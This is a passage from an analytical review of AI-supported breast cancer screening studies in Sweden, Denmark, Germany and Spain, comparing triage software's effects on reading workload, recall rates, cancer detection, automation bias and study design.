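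A reader who was unsure, including one reading alone, could refer the examination to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. The software failed to produce a score for 0.7% of the women, and their examinations went through ordinary double reading.

### How much reading the protocol saves

If 10,000 women attend and a tenth of them score 10, radiologists read 9,000 examinations once and 1,000 twice. That makes 11,000 readings instead of 20,000, a cut of 45%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a cut of 44.2% in the full trial, with 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, which had almost the same number of women.

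The close match is partly a coincidence. Only 7.2% of the women scored 10, which on its own would have raised the saving to about 46%. But the trial also counted readings at consensus meetings, which were about as common in both groups and so lowered the percentage saved. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 39,996 first readings, 2,875 second readings of examinations that scored 10, 306 second readings where the software had failed, and two readings at each of 1,584 consensus meetings. These add up to 46,345, the total that Lång and colleagues reported.

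Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, rather than timing the readings. On that basis, using AI for the first 40,000 women in the AI group saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. But in Norway, Hovda and colleagues found that screen reading takes only 9% of breast radiologists' working time, so a 44% cut in reading would free about 4% of their time.

The time per reading could also change. In the eye-tracking experiment by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists spent less time on examinations that the software rated as low risk and more on the others. A radiologist who knows that no colleague will check her reading might instead take longer over a low-scoring examination. MASAI's count of readings shows that radiologists read fewer examinations, but not whether they read each one more or less carefully.

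### How common cancer is in each list

Sorting by risk also changes how often a radiologist can expect to find cancer. Earlier retrospective studies with the same version of Transpara found that 87% to 90% of the cancers radiologists detect at screening, and 45% of interval cancers, score 10. In the example of 10,000 women, about 44 of the 50 cancers found at screening and four or five of the 10 interval cancers would score 10. The table applies the threshold rule from the previous section to each list, again assuming that a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms.

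| | All women | Scores 1–9, one reader | Score 10, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Women with cancer | 60 | 11 | 49 |
| Prevalence | 0.6% | 0.12% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio that justifies a flag | 8.3 | 41 | 1.0 |

Under the rule, a radiologist who reads alone should require evidence about five times as strong as in ordinary screening before recalling a woman. In the double-reading list, where the threshold is 1.0, a radiologist should recall every woman unless her images are reassuring.

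This calculation goes too far because it treats the radiologist's observation as new evidence. The software raised the score because of something in the image that she is now looking at too. If she lowers her threshold because of the score and also gives the suspicious spot its full weight, she counts the spot twice and recalls too many women. How much the score should influence her depends on how often she and the software misjudge the same images. In Gommers's experiment with misleading examinations, the cases that the software got wrong mostly misled the radiologists too, so the two readings are far from independent.

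Cancer rates on the two lists in the trial differed even more than estimated. Among the first 80,000 women, screening found cancer in one of every 14 examinations that scored 10 and in one of every 1,000 that scored 1 to 9. This is partly because fewer women scored 10 than the scale was designed to produce. The rate for scores of 1 to 9 also leaves out any cancer that the single reader missed.

A radiologist who takes her share of both lists would see more cancers in the same number of readings than under ordinary double reading, because most of the readings that triage removes are of healthy women. At the rates in the trial, 5,000 readings a year would include about 53 readings of screen-detected cancers, compared with 25 under double reading. If she read only examinations with scores of 1 to 7, she would find about one cancer a year. A programme that gives some staff mainly the low-risk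 list would therefore leave them with almost no experience of finding cancer and very little feedback on their reading.

A software update can also change the prevalence of cancer in the lists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that 87.1% of screen-detected cancers scored 10 with the version used in MASAI and 93.5% with a newer one. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 stayed at about 45%. With the newer version, the single reader would see about half as many of the cancers that screening normally finds, and more of the cancers left in her list would be the kind that radiologists tend to miss.

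### What the readers recalled

The trial team planned an early safety analysis because they thought single reading might cause radiologists to miss cancers. They would have considered stopping the trial if screening in the AI group had found no more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. Lång and colleagues published this analysis of the first 80,000 women in 2023.

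Readers recalled 2.2% of the women in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Of the women recalled, 28.3% had cancer in the AI group and 24.8% in the control group. The groups had almost the same number of false alarms, 617 and 614. Consensus meetings followed 4.0% of examinations with AI and 3.9% without. Lång and colleagues had expected more meetings with AI, both to discuss the marks and because radiologists might feel anxious about reading alone.

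The results by risk score show more of what the readers did.

| Risk score | Women | Women recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 (0.9%) | 6 | 2% |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 (2.8%) | 30 | 17% |
| 10, outside the top 1% | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
| 10H, the top 1% | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |

Radiologists still judged the images for themselves. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the top 1%, despite the instruction. If they had recalled all of them, the recall rate would have been 2.9%. In the full trial, they recalled 38.9% of 655 such women. These figures cannot show whether every dismissal was right, since some of the women may have received a cancer diagnosis later.

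Readers also kept acting on their own suspicions when the score was low. They recalled 259 women with scores of 1 to 7, of whom six had cancer. That is 42 false alarms for each cancer, so if a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, these recalls did more harm than good. Some of the women had reported a lump or another symptom, and the programme recalls such women unless the mammogram is safely normal. Symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls after single reading. Even if all 114 of those women had scores of 1 to 7, the other 145 recalls in that group came from something in the images.

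Examinations with high scores look more suspicious, so even radiologists who had never seen a score would have recalled more of those women. The rise in the recall rate from 0.9% to 38.6% in the table therefore doesn't prove that the score changed the radiologists' readiness to flag.

### More cancers found, and slightly fewer missed

Two later analyses cover all the women in the trial. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, those that screening missed, after two years of follow-up. Lund University gives the numbers of interval cancers used to calculate the rates.

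| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Consensus meetings | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 83 more recalls than the control group, with 76 more cancers found and seven more false alarms. The increase in the recall rate could be due to chance, but the increases in cancers found and in the share of recalls that found cancer are unlikely to be. If each recall takes an hour and each reading a minute, as Hovda and colleagues assume, the extra recalls took about a tenth of the time that the trial saved on reading.

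Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours. Screening with AI found 226 invasive tumours of up to 20 millimetres, compared with 168 without it. The numbers of larger invasive tumours were similar (44 with AI and 48 without). Screening with AI also found more in situ cancers, 68 compared with 45. These have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue and cause the most concern about overdiagnosis. Each group had three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the type least likely to harm a woman. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade.

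Invasive lobular cancer went against the trend. Readers found 31 of these cancers with AI and 40 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and Hernström and colleagues wondered whether they tend to receive low AI scores, though an earlier retrospective study does not support this. If low scores did make radiologists less attentive, they would probably miss subtle cancers like these first.

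The trial mainly tested whether reading less would lead to more interval cancers. Before it began, the team decided to accept at most 20% more in the AI group, a limit known as a non-inferiority margin. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a range of uncertainty from 35% fewer to 18% more, the top of which is just inside the limit. The trial therefore makes a serious increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI prevents them. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

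Sensitivity rose, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But sensitivity is calculated only from cancers that have been found. Screening and follow-up together found 420 cancers with AI and 355 without it. The women were randomly assigned, so about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Some of the 65 additional cancers may have undetected counterparts in the control group that the next screening round may find. Others might never have caused harm. The next round should help show how many there are of each kind.

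The AI group's advantage grew during the trial, from 20% more cancers found in the first analysis to 29% more at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to reading with AI and came to trust it more as the results for recalled women came back. Subtracting the first totals from the final ones gives rough rates of 7.2 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 4.6 without, among the last 26,000 women screened. The rate with AI had risen since the first analysis and the rate without it had fallen, but chance could explain the whole change.

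If trust in the software was growing, that also carries a risk. Lång and colleagues had warned that good results could lead radiologists to rely on it too much over time. Radiologists received results only for recalled women, so they could not learn from them when they had wrongly trusted a low score.

### One package, one reading unit

MASAI tested triage, a visible score, marks and an instruction to recall as a single package. The trial shows that the package let radiologists do 44% fewer readings without missing many more cancers, and probably while finding more, but one part may have done harm that another offset.

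In a Spanish study of about 12,000 women, two radiologists read every examination with AI support. On the mammograms, cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 and recall from 6.2% to 6.6%, compared with similar women screened earlier. Hernström and colleagues judge the gain in detection to be similar to their own for women of the same age. This suggests that most of the additional cancers in MASAI came from the scores and marks, and that triage mainly reduced the number of readings. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Spanish women were not randomised and about half of the examinations used another imaging method.

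Lång and colleagues take the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the scores and marks did not cause harmful automation bias. But that rate measures only one kind of mistake. A radiologist who relaxes because the score is low will miss cancers and may well raise fewer false alarms. Interval cancers are a better test, and the overall result is reassuring, but better reading of high-scoring examinations could have hidden worse reading of low-scoring ones.

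The trial team could separate some of these effects using the trial's mammograms, which it is keeping to test later versions of the software. The control group's examinations never went through Transpara, but if the team scored them now, it could compare the two groups' recalls at each score. At a score of 10, two radiologists read each examination in both groups, and the second could always see the first one's opinion, so any difference in recall would come from what the software showed them and from the instruction. At lower scores, the difference would also include the effect of losing the second reader.

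The readers' knowledge of the groups is harder to correct for. A radiologist who knows that she is reading alone in a closely watched trial may take more care than she would in the third year of routine use. Two of the sixteen readers, including Lång, were also investigators in the trial. Throughout the trial, the unit monitored whether its overall recall rate fell below the pre-trial 2.1%. If the readers knew this, they may have recalled more women than they otherwise would have.

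All the reading was done at a single unit in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and they already recalled very few women. Programmes with less experienced readers or higher recall rates have more false alarms to prevent, but their readers may also be more easily swayed by the AI. The Malmö results do not show how well the same approach would work in those programmes.

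### The Danish programme, before and after

The Capital Region of Denmark, around Copenhagen, introduced triage in routine screening in November 2021, while MASAI was still running. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 60,751 women aged 50 to 69 screened in the year before with 58,246 screened in the year after.

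The region also used Transpara, but it started more cautiously than the Swedish trial. One senior radiologist read each examination with a score of up to 5, or up to 7 from May 2022, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a set of training conference slides by Ilse Vejborg, who heads the programme, reports that the two readers worked without seeing each other's assessment and were not instructed to recall women with the highest scores. In the low-risk group, the software counted as the first reader and the radiologist as the second. If they disagreed, the examination went to a consensus discussion. Radiologists always made the final decision, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*.

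One radiologist instead of two read 66.9% of the examinations, which cut the number of readings by 33.5%. The recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, while cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. False alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the PPV of recall rose from 22.6% to 33.6%. Unlike the Swedish readers, the Danish readers recalled fewer women after the change.

The fall in recall looks much smaller when compared with earlier years. Vejborg's slides show that the region recalled 2.5% of women in the previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020, and the national rate has been about 2.4% since 2016. The 3.09% in the year before AI was therefore unusually high, and the rate with AI was a return to normal. The choice of comparison also affects the estimate of work saved. Vejborg estimates that examining one recalled woman takes as long as 30 to 50 readings. About 370 fewer women needed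 this examination than at the previous year's rate, which is equivalent to 11,000 to 18,000 readings on top of the 39,000 that triage saved. Compared with the earlier round's 2.5%, the difference is only about 26 women, so almost all of that additional saving disappears.

The increase in cancer detection has a similar weakness. The median time since a woman's last screening was 845 days before AI and 993 days with it, so cancers had about five more months to grow. Vejborg's slides compare women with similar intervals, and detection was still higher in the AI period. Among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, it was 9.6 per 1,000 with AI and 6.4 without. But most women in the AI period had waited longer, so this comparison covers only an unusual minority of them. For shorter and longer intervals, the differences could be due to chance.

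Two American radiologists, Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald, raised other objections in an editorial that RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* summarises. They argued that the minimum follow-up of 180 days was too short to show missed cancers, and noted that more of the cancers radiologists found with AI were in situ. They concluded that finding more cancers might not lead to fewer interval cancers or better outcomes for women.

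The Danish figures are more useful as evidence about radiologists who read alone. By the end of 2022, single readers had recalled 215 of 53,438 women in the low-risk group (0.40%), and 14 of those recalled had cancer. In MASAI, readers recalled 0.9% of women with scores of 1 to 7, more than twice the Danish rate, and found about as many cancers per 1,000 women. The Danish women were older on average, and the Swedish programme's recalls for symptoms explain part of the difference. Requiring a consensus discussion when a reader disagreed with the software may also have filtered out some of the weaker suspicions.

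All 14 cancers were new findings or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists could compare the images with earlier ones, which the software could not do. This is the clearest evidence in either programme of what a human reader adds when the software rates an examination as low risk. Giving the software the earlier images may not replace that reader. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of a different use of AI, with 30,724 examinations by tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers. In that study, earlier images did not significantly improve the software's ability to tell women with cancer from women without it.

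Danish radiologists also dismissed some of the software's strongest warnings. RSNA shows a 67-year-old woman's mammogram that had a score of 10, on which the software scored calcium in an artery 85 out of 100. Both radiologists recognised the calcium as harmless and did not recall her.

According to AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases*, Lauritzen and colleagues wrote that they aimed to measure the effects of triage, AI support during the read and access to earlier images separately. Lauritzen has reported on a longer period in an abstract that covers 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3% and specificity from 97.9% to 98.3%, while the number of readings fell by 36%. The "interval cancer ratio" in the abstract fell from 30.3% to 26.7%, but this repeats the sensitivity result, because the ratio is 100% minus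 sensitivity. Together with the detection rates of 6.5 and 7.8 per 1,000, these ratios imply about 2.8 interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000 women in both periods. The ratio improved because screening found more cancers.

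## Labels of normal and warnings after the read

In Malmö, the software scored every examination and radiologists knew the score before they looked at the images. The German PRAIM study tested software that gives radiologists its estimate only when that estimate is very low or very high. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists worked in 547 combinations, which the study calls reader sets, and used mammography machines from five manufacturers. The study's main difficulty was that radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, instead of women being assigned to groups.

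### What the German readers saw

The software, Vara MG, has its own viewer, in which radiologists display mammograms and write their reports. Vara MG scores each examination from 0 to 1, using earlier mammograms where they exist. One model, tuned for sensitivity, picks out examinations that almost certainly show no cancer, and another, tuned for specificity, picks out the few that look highly suspicious. The developers set the cut-offs on older German screening data so that about 60% of examinations would get a "normal" tag and about 1.5% would trigger a warning.

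The normal tag appears in the worklist before the radiologist opens the images. The viewer shows her no further AI output while she reads. If she reports an examination as normal that the AI rated highly suspicious, the safety net warning appears. Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* shows an example with a white square around the suspicious region. She has to either accept the warning and change her assessment, or reject it. For the roughly 40% of examinations between the two cut-offs, she gets no AI output.

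This design is based on the idea that software is most reliable at the two ends of its scale. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an earlier test on stored mammograms that supported this idea. The software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, both worse than the average radiologist's 87.2% and 93.4%. Radiologists combined with the software's tags and warnings reached 89.8% and 94.4%. But the test used old readings, so no radiologist had to decide whether to believe a warning.

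PRAIM counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers submitted the report in the Vara viewer. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in this group, more than half, only one reader used the viewer, and the other read in software that showed no AI output. The remaining 201,079 women formed the control group. The software scored their examinations too, but their readers worked in other viewers and got no warnings. Some of these readers had, however, already seen the "normal" tags in the Vara worklist.

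### What became of the warnings

| Step in the AI group | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of all examinations |
| Reader called it normal and saw the warning | 2,233 | 56% |
| Reader accepted the warning | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus meeting recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Woman had breast cancer | 204 | 38% |

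In the other 1,726 examinations that the software rated highly suspicious, the viewer gave no warning, presumably because the radiologist had flagged the examination herself. Warnings were rare, about one for every 117 women. The recalls that followed from them found 204 cancers and led to 337 false alarms, or fewer than two false alarms for each cancer, compared with almost six across the whole AI group.

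Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may overstate the effect, because German readers work independently and the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same examinations. Most of the cancers appear to have been additional, however, since they amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group and the study's adjusted estimate of the overall gain in detection is 1.0 per 1,000.

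Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 19% of the AI group's other cancers. In the adjusted comparison, in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 and invasive cancers from 4.8 to 5.2, but only the in situ increase was statistically significant. Readers with AI also found more of the slowest-growing invasive cancers (grade 1) and fewer of the fastest-growing (grade 3). Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious concern here than in MASAI, where most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours.

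Radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, more than half of those they saw, and nobody yet knows how many of these women had cancer. Of the accepted warnings, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. If radiologists had accepted and rejected warnings at random, they would have missed about 220 cancers among the rejected ones, more than the safety net found in total. They surely did better than that. If 99 in 100 rejections were correct, they missed only about a dozen.

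Eisemann and colleagues left it to follow-up after two to three years, when interval cancers and the next screening round should show which rejected warnings were mistakes. The control group could help because the software rated 3,140 of its examinations as highly suspicious but readers saw no warnings. If the women in this subgroup whom both readers called normal later develop cancer much more often than the women whose warnings a reader rejected, the readers were choosing well which warnings to reject.

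The warnings took little time to read. The median reading time for safety-net examinations was 99 seconds, or about 61 hours for all 2,233 at that rate. The resulting recalls would have taken 541 hours if each recalled woman takes an hour of a radiologist's time, as Hovda and colleagues assume in Norway.

### The examinations labelled normal

The software labeled 56.7% of all examinations as normal. It also rated the control group's examinations, so the published counts allow a comparison between the two groups, but only a rough one, because some of the control group's readers had seen the label in the Vara worklist before they read the images in other software.

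| Examinations rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

Consensus meetings still reviewed 8,032 examinations labelled "normal", but that doesn't mean radiologists often overruled the label. One flag is enough to call a meeting, and many of the flags may have come from radiologists who were using another viewer and saw no label.

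In the AI group, recalls of these women led to 1,885 false alarms and found 20 cancers, or about 94 false alarms per cancer. If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, as in the earlier examples, these recalls did more harm than good. The AI group's readers recalled slightly more of these women than the control group's did, so the raw counts don't support Eisemann and colleagues' suggestion that the label may make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman. But the two groups had a different mix of radiologists, and some recall more women than others.

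Readers in the AI group found cancer among these examinations about half as often as readers in the control group. The labels may have made radiologists less attentive, but with only 45 cancers in all, chance could just about explain the gap. Radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain it. If a reader noticed something suspicious in an examination labelled "normal" and switched to her usual viewer to describe it, she moved a likely cancer into the control group. Only the interval cancers can show whether readers missed more cancers when they saw the label.

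Either the "normal" tag or the easier images could explain the shorter reading times. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those without AI output. The means were 39 and 67 seconds, a difference of about 43%. Radiologists would probably have read the tagged examinations faster anyway, because the software tags images with little in them to examine. Eisemann and colleagues could time readings only in the Vara viewer, so they couldn't measure how long the same kind of examination took without the tag.

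Gommers and colleagues did make this comparison in their eye-tracking experiment, where the same radiologists spent five seconds less on low-risk examinations when they had AI. If the German readers responded similarly, the tag explains only part of the difference between 16 and 30 seconds. A shorter reading may also be a sensible use of time when cancer is so rare. The 99 seconds spent on a safety-net examination are not a good measure of care either, because they include reading the warning and looking at the images again.

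### Radiologists who switched viewers

During the study, the researchers learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists were choosing examinations by their label. They used the Vara viewer to read all the examinations tagged "normal", then closed it and read the rest in their usual software.

Radiologists had practical reasons to use the Vara viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and their old viewer for suspicious ones. The Vara viewer has a separate tab that presents the "normal" examinations one after another, so radiologists can read them quickly. Suspicious examinations usually go to a consensus meeting, which is easier if all the readers have marked the images in the same software, because markings made in one viewer don't display reliably in another. A radiologist whose colleagues used the old viewer therefore had reason to use it too. For part of the study, the Vara viewer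 also lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images at once and is useful for examining a suspicious spot.

As a result, the control group had a larger share of the examinations that the software could not call normal (46.7%, against 40.6% in the AI group), and almost all the cancers are among these. A plain comparison would therefore underestimate how many more cancers radiologists find with AI. Eisemann and colleagues call this selection bias severe and changed their analysis because of it. They simulated data with the same bias to see which statistical method recovered the true effect. Only one of the methods they considered was unbiased and had enough statistical power.

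That method, overlap weighting, uses a propensity score, the estimated probability that an examination is in the AI group. The researchers calculated the score based on which radiologists read the examination and whether the software rated it as normal. An examination with score e gets a weight of 1 − e if it is in the AI group and e if it is in the control group, so examinations that could easily have been in either group count most.

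Suppose a pair of radiologists reads 1,000 examinations rated normal and 1,000 others, and 90% of those rated normal and 30% of the others end up in the AI group.

| | Rated normal | Not rated normal |
|---|---|---|
| AI group | 900 × 0.1 = 90 | 300 × 0.7 = 210 |
| Control group | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 700 × 0.3 = 210 |

Before weighting, normal examinations make up three-quarters of this pair's AI group and one-eighth of its control group. After weighting, they make up 30% of both, so a difference in cancers found can no longer come from the mix of examinations. The method does the same for every reader set, so each set's work with AI is compared with its own work without it. A set that always used the viewer has a score of 1, and its examinations get a weight of zero because it has no examinations without AI to compare them with.

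The weighting changed the results considerably.

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, modelled | Control group, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the raw figures, the AI group had 16% more recalls and 7% more cancers found. In the model, it had 2.5% fewer recalls (uncertainty range 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more) and 17.6% more cancers found (5.7% to 30.8% more).

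Correcting for the software's ratings explains the change in cancers found but not the change in recalls. If the share of examinations rated normal had been the same in both groups, the published counts imply 46.6 recalls per 1,000 with AI and 36.4 without, a wider gap than in the raw figures. The reversal must therefore come from the comparison within reader sets. Radiologists who used the Vara viewer most were apparently those who recalled more women anyway. So the finding that AI left the recall rate about the same rests mainly on radiologists who switched between the two viewers, and they may not respond to AI as those who used it most do.

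Overlap weighting can balance only what the researchers put into the propensity score. Examinations without a "normal" tag range from nearly clean images to ones with an obvious tumour. If radiologists switched to the old viewer after seeing something suspicious, the control group would still contain more women who needed a recall, and AI would appear to cause fewer recalls than it does. The radiologists' accounts suggest that they mostly went by the tag, which the score includes, but convenience at the consensus meeting gave them a reason to switch for suspicious images in particular.

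Eisemann and colleagues found that the gain in cancer detection remained 17.6% when they also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and supervision, and was 19.0% when they adjusted for individual readers instead of reader sets. A placebo analysis, which replaced AI with a sham intervention, found a difference of 0.8% (uncertainty range −9.9% to 11.6%). This makes a large remaining bias unlikely, but a bias of a few per cent is still possible. PRAIM is therefore good evidence against a large rise in recalls but weak evidence that AI reduced them.

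### Whether a late warning protects the reader's judgement

Eisemann and colleagues claim that warning radiologists only after they have called an examination normal limits automation bias. The reasoning is plausible, because by then the radiologist has searched the images without marks that could narrow her search. The warning can also lead her to add a flag but not to withdraw one. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment, readers lost most of the cancers they gave up after seeing the software's scores by withdrawing flags.

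PRAIM did not test the claim, since no group of readers saw the marks from the start. The 48% acceptance rate doesn't test it either, because it counts both radiologists who recognised a cancer they had missed and radiologists who deferred to the software. Consensus meetings decided against recalling half of the women whose warnings a reader had accepted. Some of those readers may have deferred too easily, or they may have sensibly left a doubtful case to the meeting.

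The worklist tag also gives readers information before they open the images. Eisemann and colleagues write that labelling examinations as normal "may exploit automation bias", though they credit the warnings with limiting this bias. A missing tag is informative too, because readers in the AI group found cancer in one of every 64 examinations without a tag and in one of every 7,700 with one. A radiologist who opens an untagged examination therefore has good reason to be more suspicious, even though the viewer has shown her no score.

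The safety net could also change readings in which it gives no warning. A radiologist who expects a warning if she misses something obvious may search less thoroughly, and may take the absence of a warning as confirmation that the images are normal. But the software triggers a warning for only 1.5% of examinations, and a cancer that it rates in the middle of its scale gets neither a warning nor a tag. PRAIM has no data on how radiologists searched, so it is unknown whether they relied on the warnings in this way. Measuring how much the timing matters would take a trial that randomly assigned readers to see marks from the start, after the read or not at all.

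The German readers knew part of the software's assessment from the start, as did the readers in Gommers's experiment on the timing of marks. Neither study shows what happens when a radiologist sees none of it until she has finished reading the images.

The manufacturer had a large part in the study. University of Lübeck's *A prospective, multicenter observational study of an integrated AI system* describes PRAIM as a joint project of the university hospital and MX Health Care, the company that developed Vara. The second author, Stefan Bunk, is a cofounder and the chief technology officer of Vara. The company also monitored the software's output during the study, in line with the rules for medical devices already on the market. According to Vara (2024), the epidemiologist Alexander Katalinic of the University of Lübeck led the study.

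Eisemann and colleagues disclosed the selective reading in detail, although it complicated their result. They also published the anonymised data and the code, so other researchers can repeat the weighting with different assumptions. The claim about automation bias is supported only by reasoning. Because the interval cancers were still unknown, the same is true of part of the paper's closing call for urgent efforts to promote AI in screening programmes.

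### Examinations that nobody reads

Readers found so few cancers among the examinations the software rated normal that the researchers repeated the analysis as if that rating had been final in the AI group, with no reading, consensus meeting or recall.

| Compared with ordinary double reading | AI group as it was | If nobody read the examinations rated normal |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +17.6% | +16.7% |
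| Consensus meetings | +1.4% | −19.4% |
| Recalls | −2.5% | −15.0% |

The modelled recall rate falls to 32.6 per 1,000, against 38.3 in the control group. Examinations rated normal accounted for 16% of the AI group's recalls but only 1.2% of its cancers, so removing them would miss few cancers. The number of readings would fall by 56.7%, but reading time would fall somewhat less because radiologists already read these examinations faster. They made up 59% of the AI group's examinations but, at the mean reading times, about 46% of its reading time. The programme would also avoid 1,905 recalls. At an hour each, these would take more than half as long as reading all 154,891 examinations twice at the mean of 39 seconds (about 3,400 hours).

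The scenario assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study, but the share of women with a screen-detected cancer in their lists would rise from 0.64% to 1.57%. Under the threshold rule, with a missed cancer again as bad as 20 false alarms, the likelihood ratio that justifies a flag would fall from 7.8 to 3.1. If radiologists adjusted even partly to this lower threshold, they would recall more women than the scenario predicts, and the 15% reduction could shrink or disappear. The count of lost cancers also includes only those that the German readers found, so if the label made readers in the AI group less attentive, their 20 of 1,679 cancers (1.2%) in examinations rated normal would understate the loss. In the control group, where only some readers had seen the label, the share was 25 of 1,202 (2.1%).

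Katalinic and Bunk both want programmes to discuss replacing a reader with software. Katalinic told Inside Precision Medicine that AI should be able to replace at least one of the two radiologists, though perhaps only for mammograms tagged "normal". This is more cautious than the scenario, which removes both radiologists.

Researchers had proposed leaving examinations unread well before PRAIM. The feasibility study *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* tested different cut-offs on 2,652 mammograms from earlier experiments, which an AI system scored on a 10-point scale. Leaving those that scored 5 or less unread would have cut readings by 47% and missed 7% of the cancers that radiologists had found. With a cut-off of 2, the figures were 17% and 1%. A later simulation by José Luis Raya-Povedano and colleagues in Córdoba could not show how radiologists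 would perform if they read only the most suspicious 30% of examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists*.

### The trial in Córdoba

The Córdoba group then tested the approach prospectively. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the method. The trial screened 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 between March 2022 and January 2024, 17,333 with ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 with tomosynthesis. It excluded women with breast implants or with signs or symptoms of cancer, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

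The team applied two reading strategies to every woman's examination. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it independently without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara first scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's support. Because every examination went through both strategies, differences between groups of women could not affect the comparison. Radiologists also read every examination at least twice, so no woman in the trial depended on the software alone.

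| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False alarms | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| PPV of recall | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 15% more cancers, but it raised recalls by 14.8%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a relative increase of at most 5%, so by OncoDaily's account the strategy failed its test on recalls. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, both write that it passed, but a 14.8% rise exceeds the 5% limit.

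PRAIM's scenario predicted that leaving examinations unread would cut recalls by 15%, but in Córdoba recalls rose by almost the same proportion. One probable reason is that the Córdoba programme has no consensus meeting or arbitration and recalls a woman if either reader wants to. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes this rule in a study of an earlier period, and the trial's registry entry, as reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, also specifies reading without consensus. In Germany, consensus meetings stopped half of the flags that readers had added after a warning, whereas in Córdoba every such flag became a recall.

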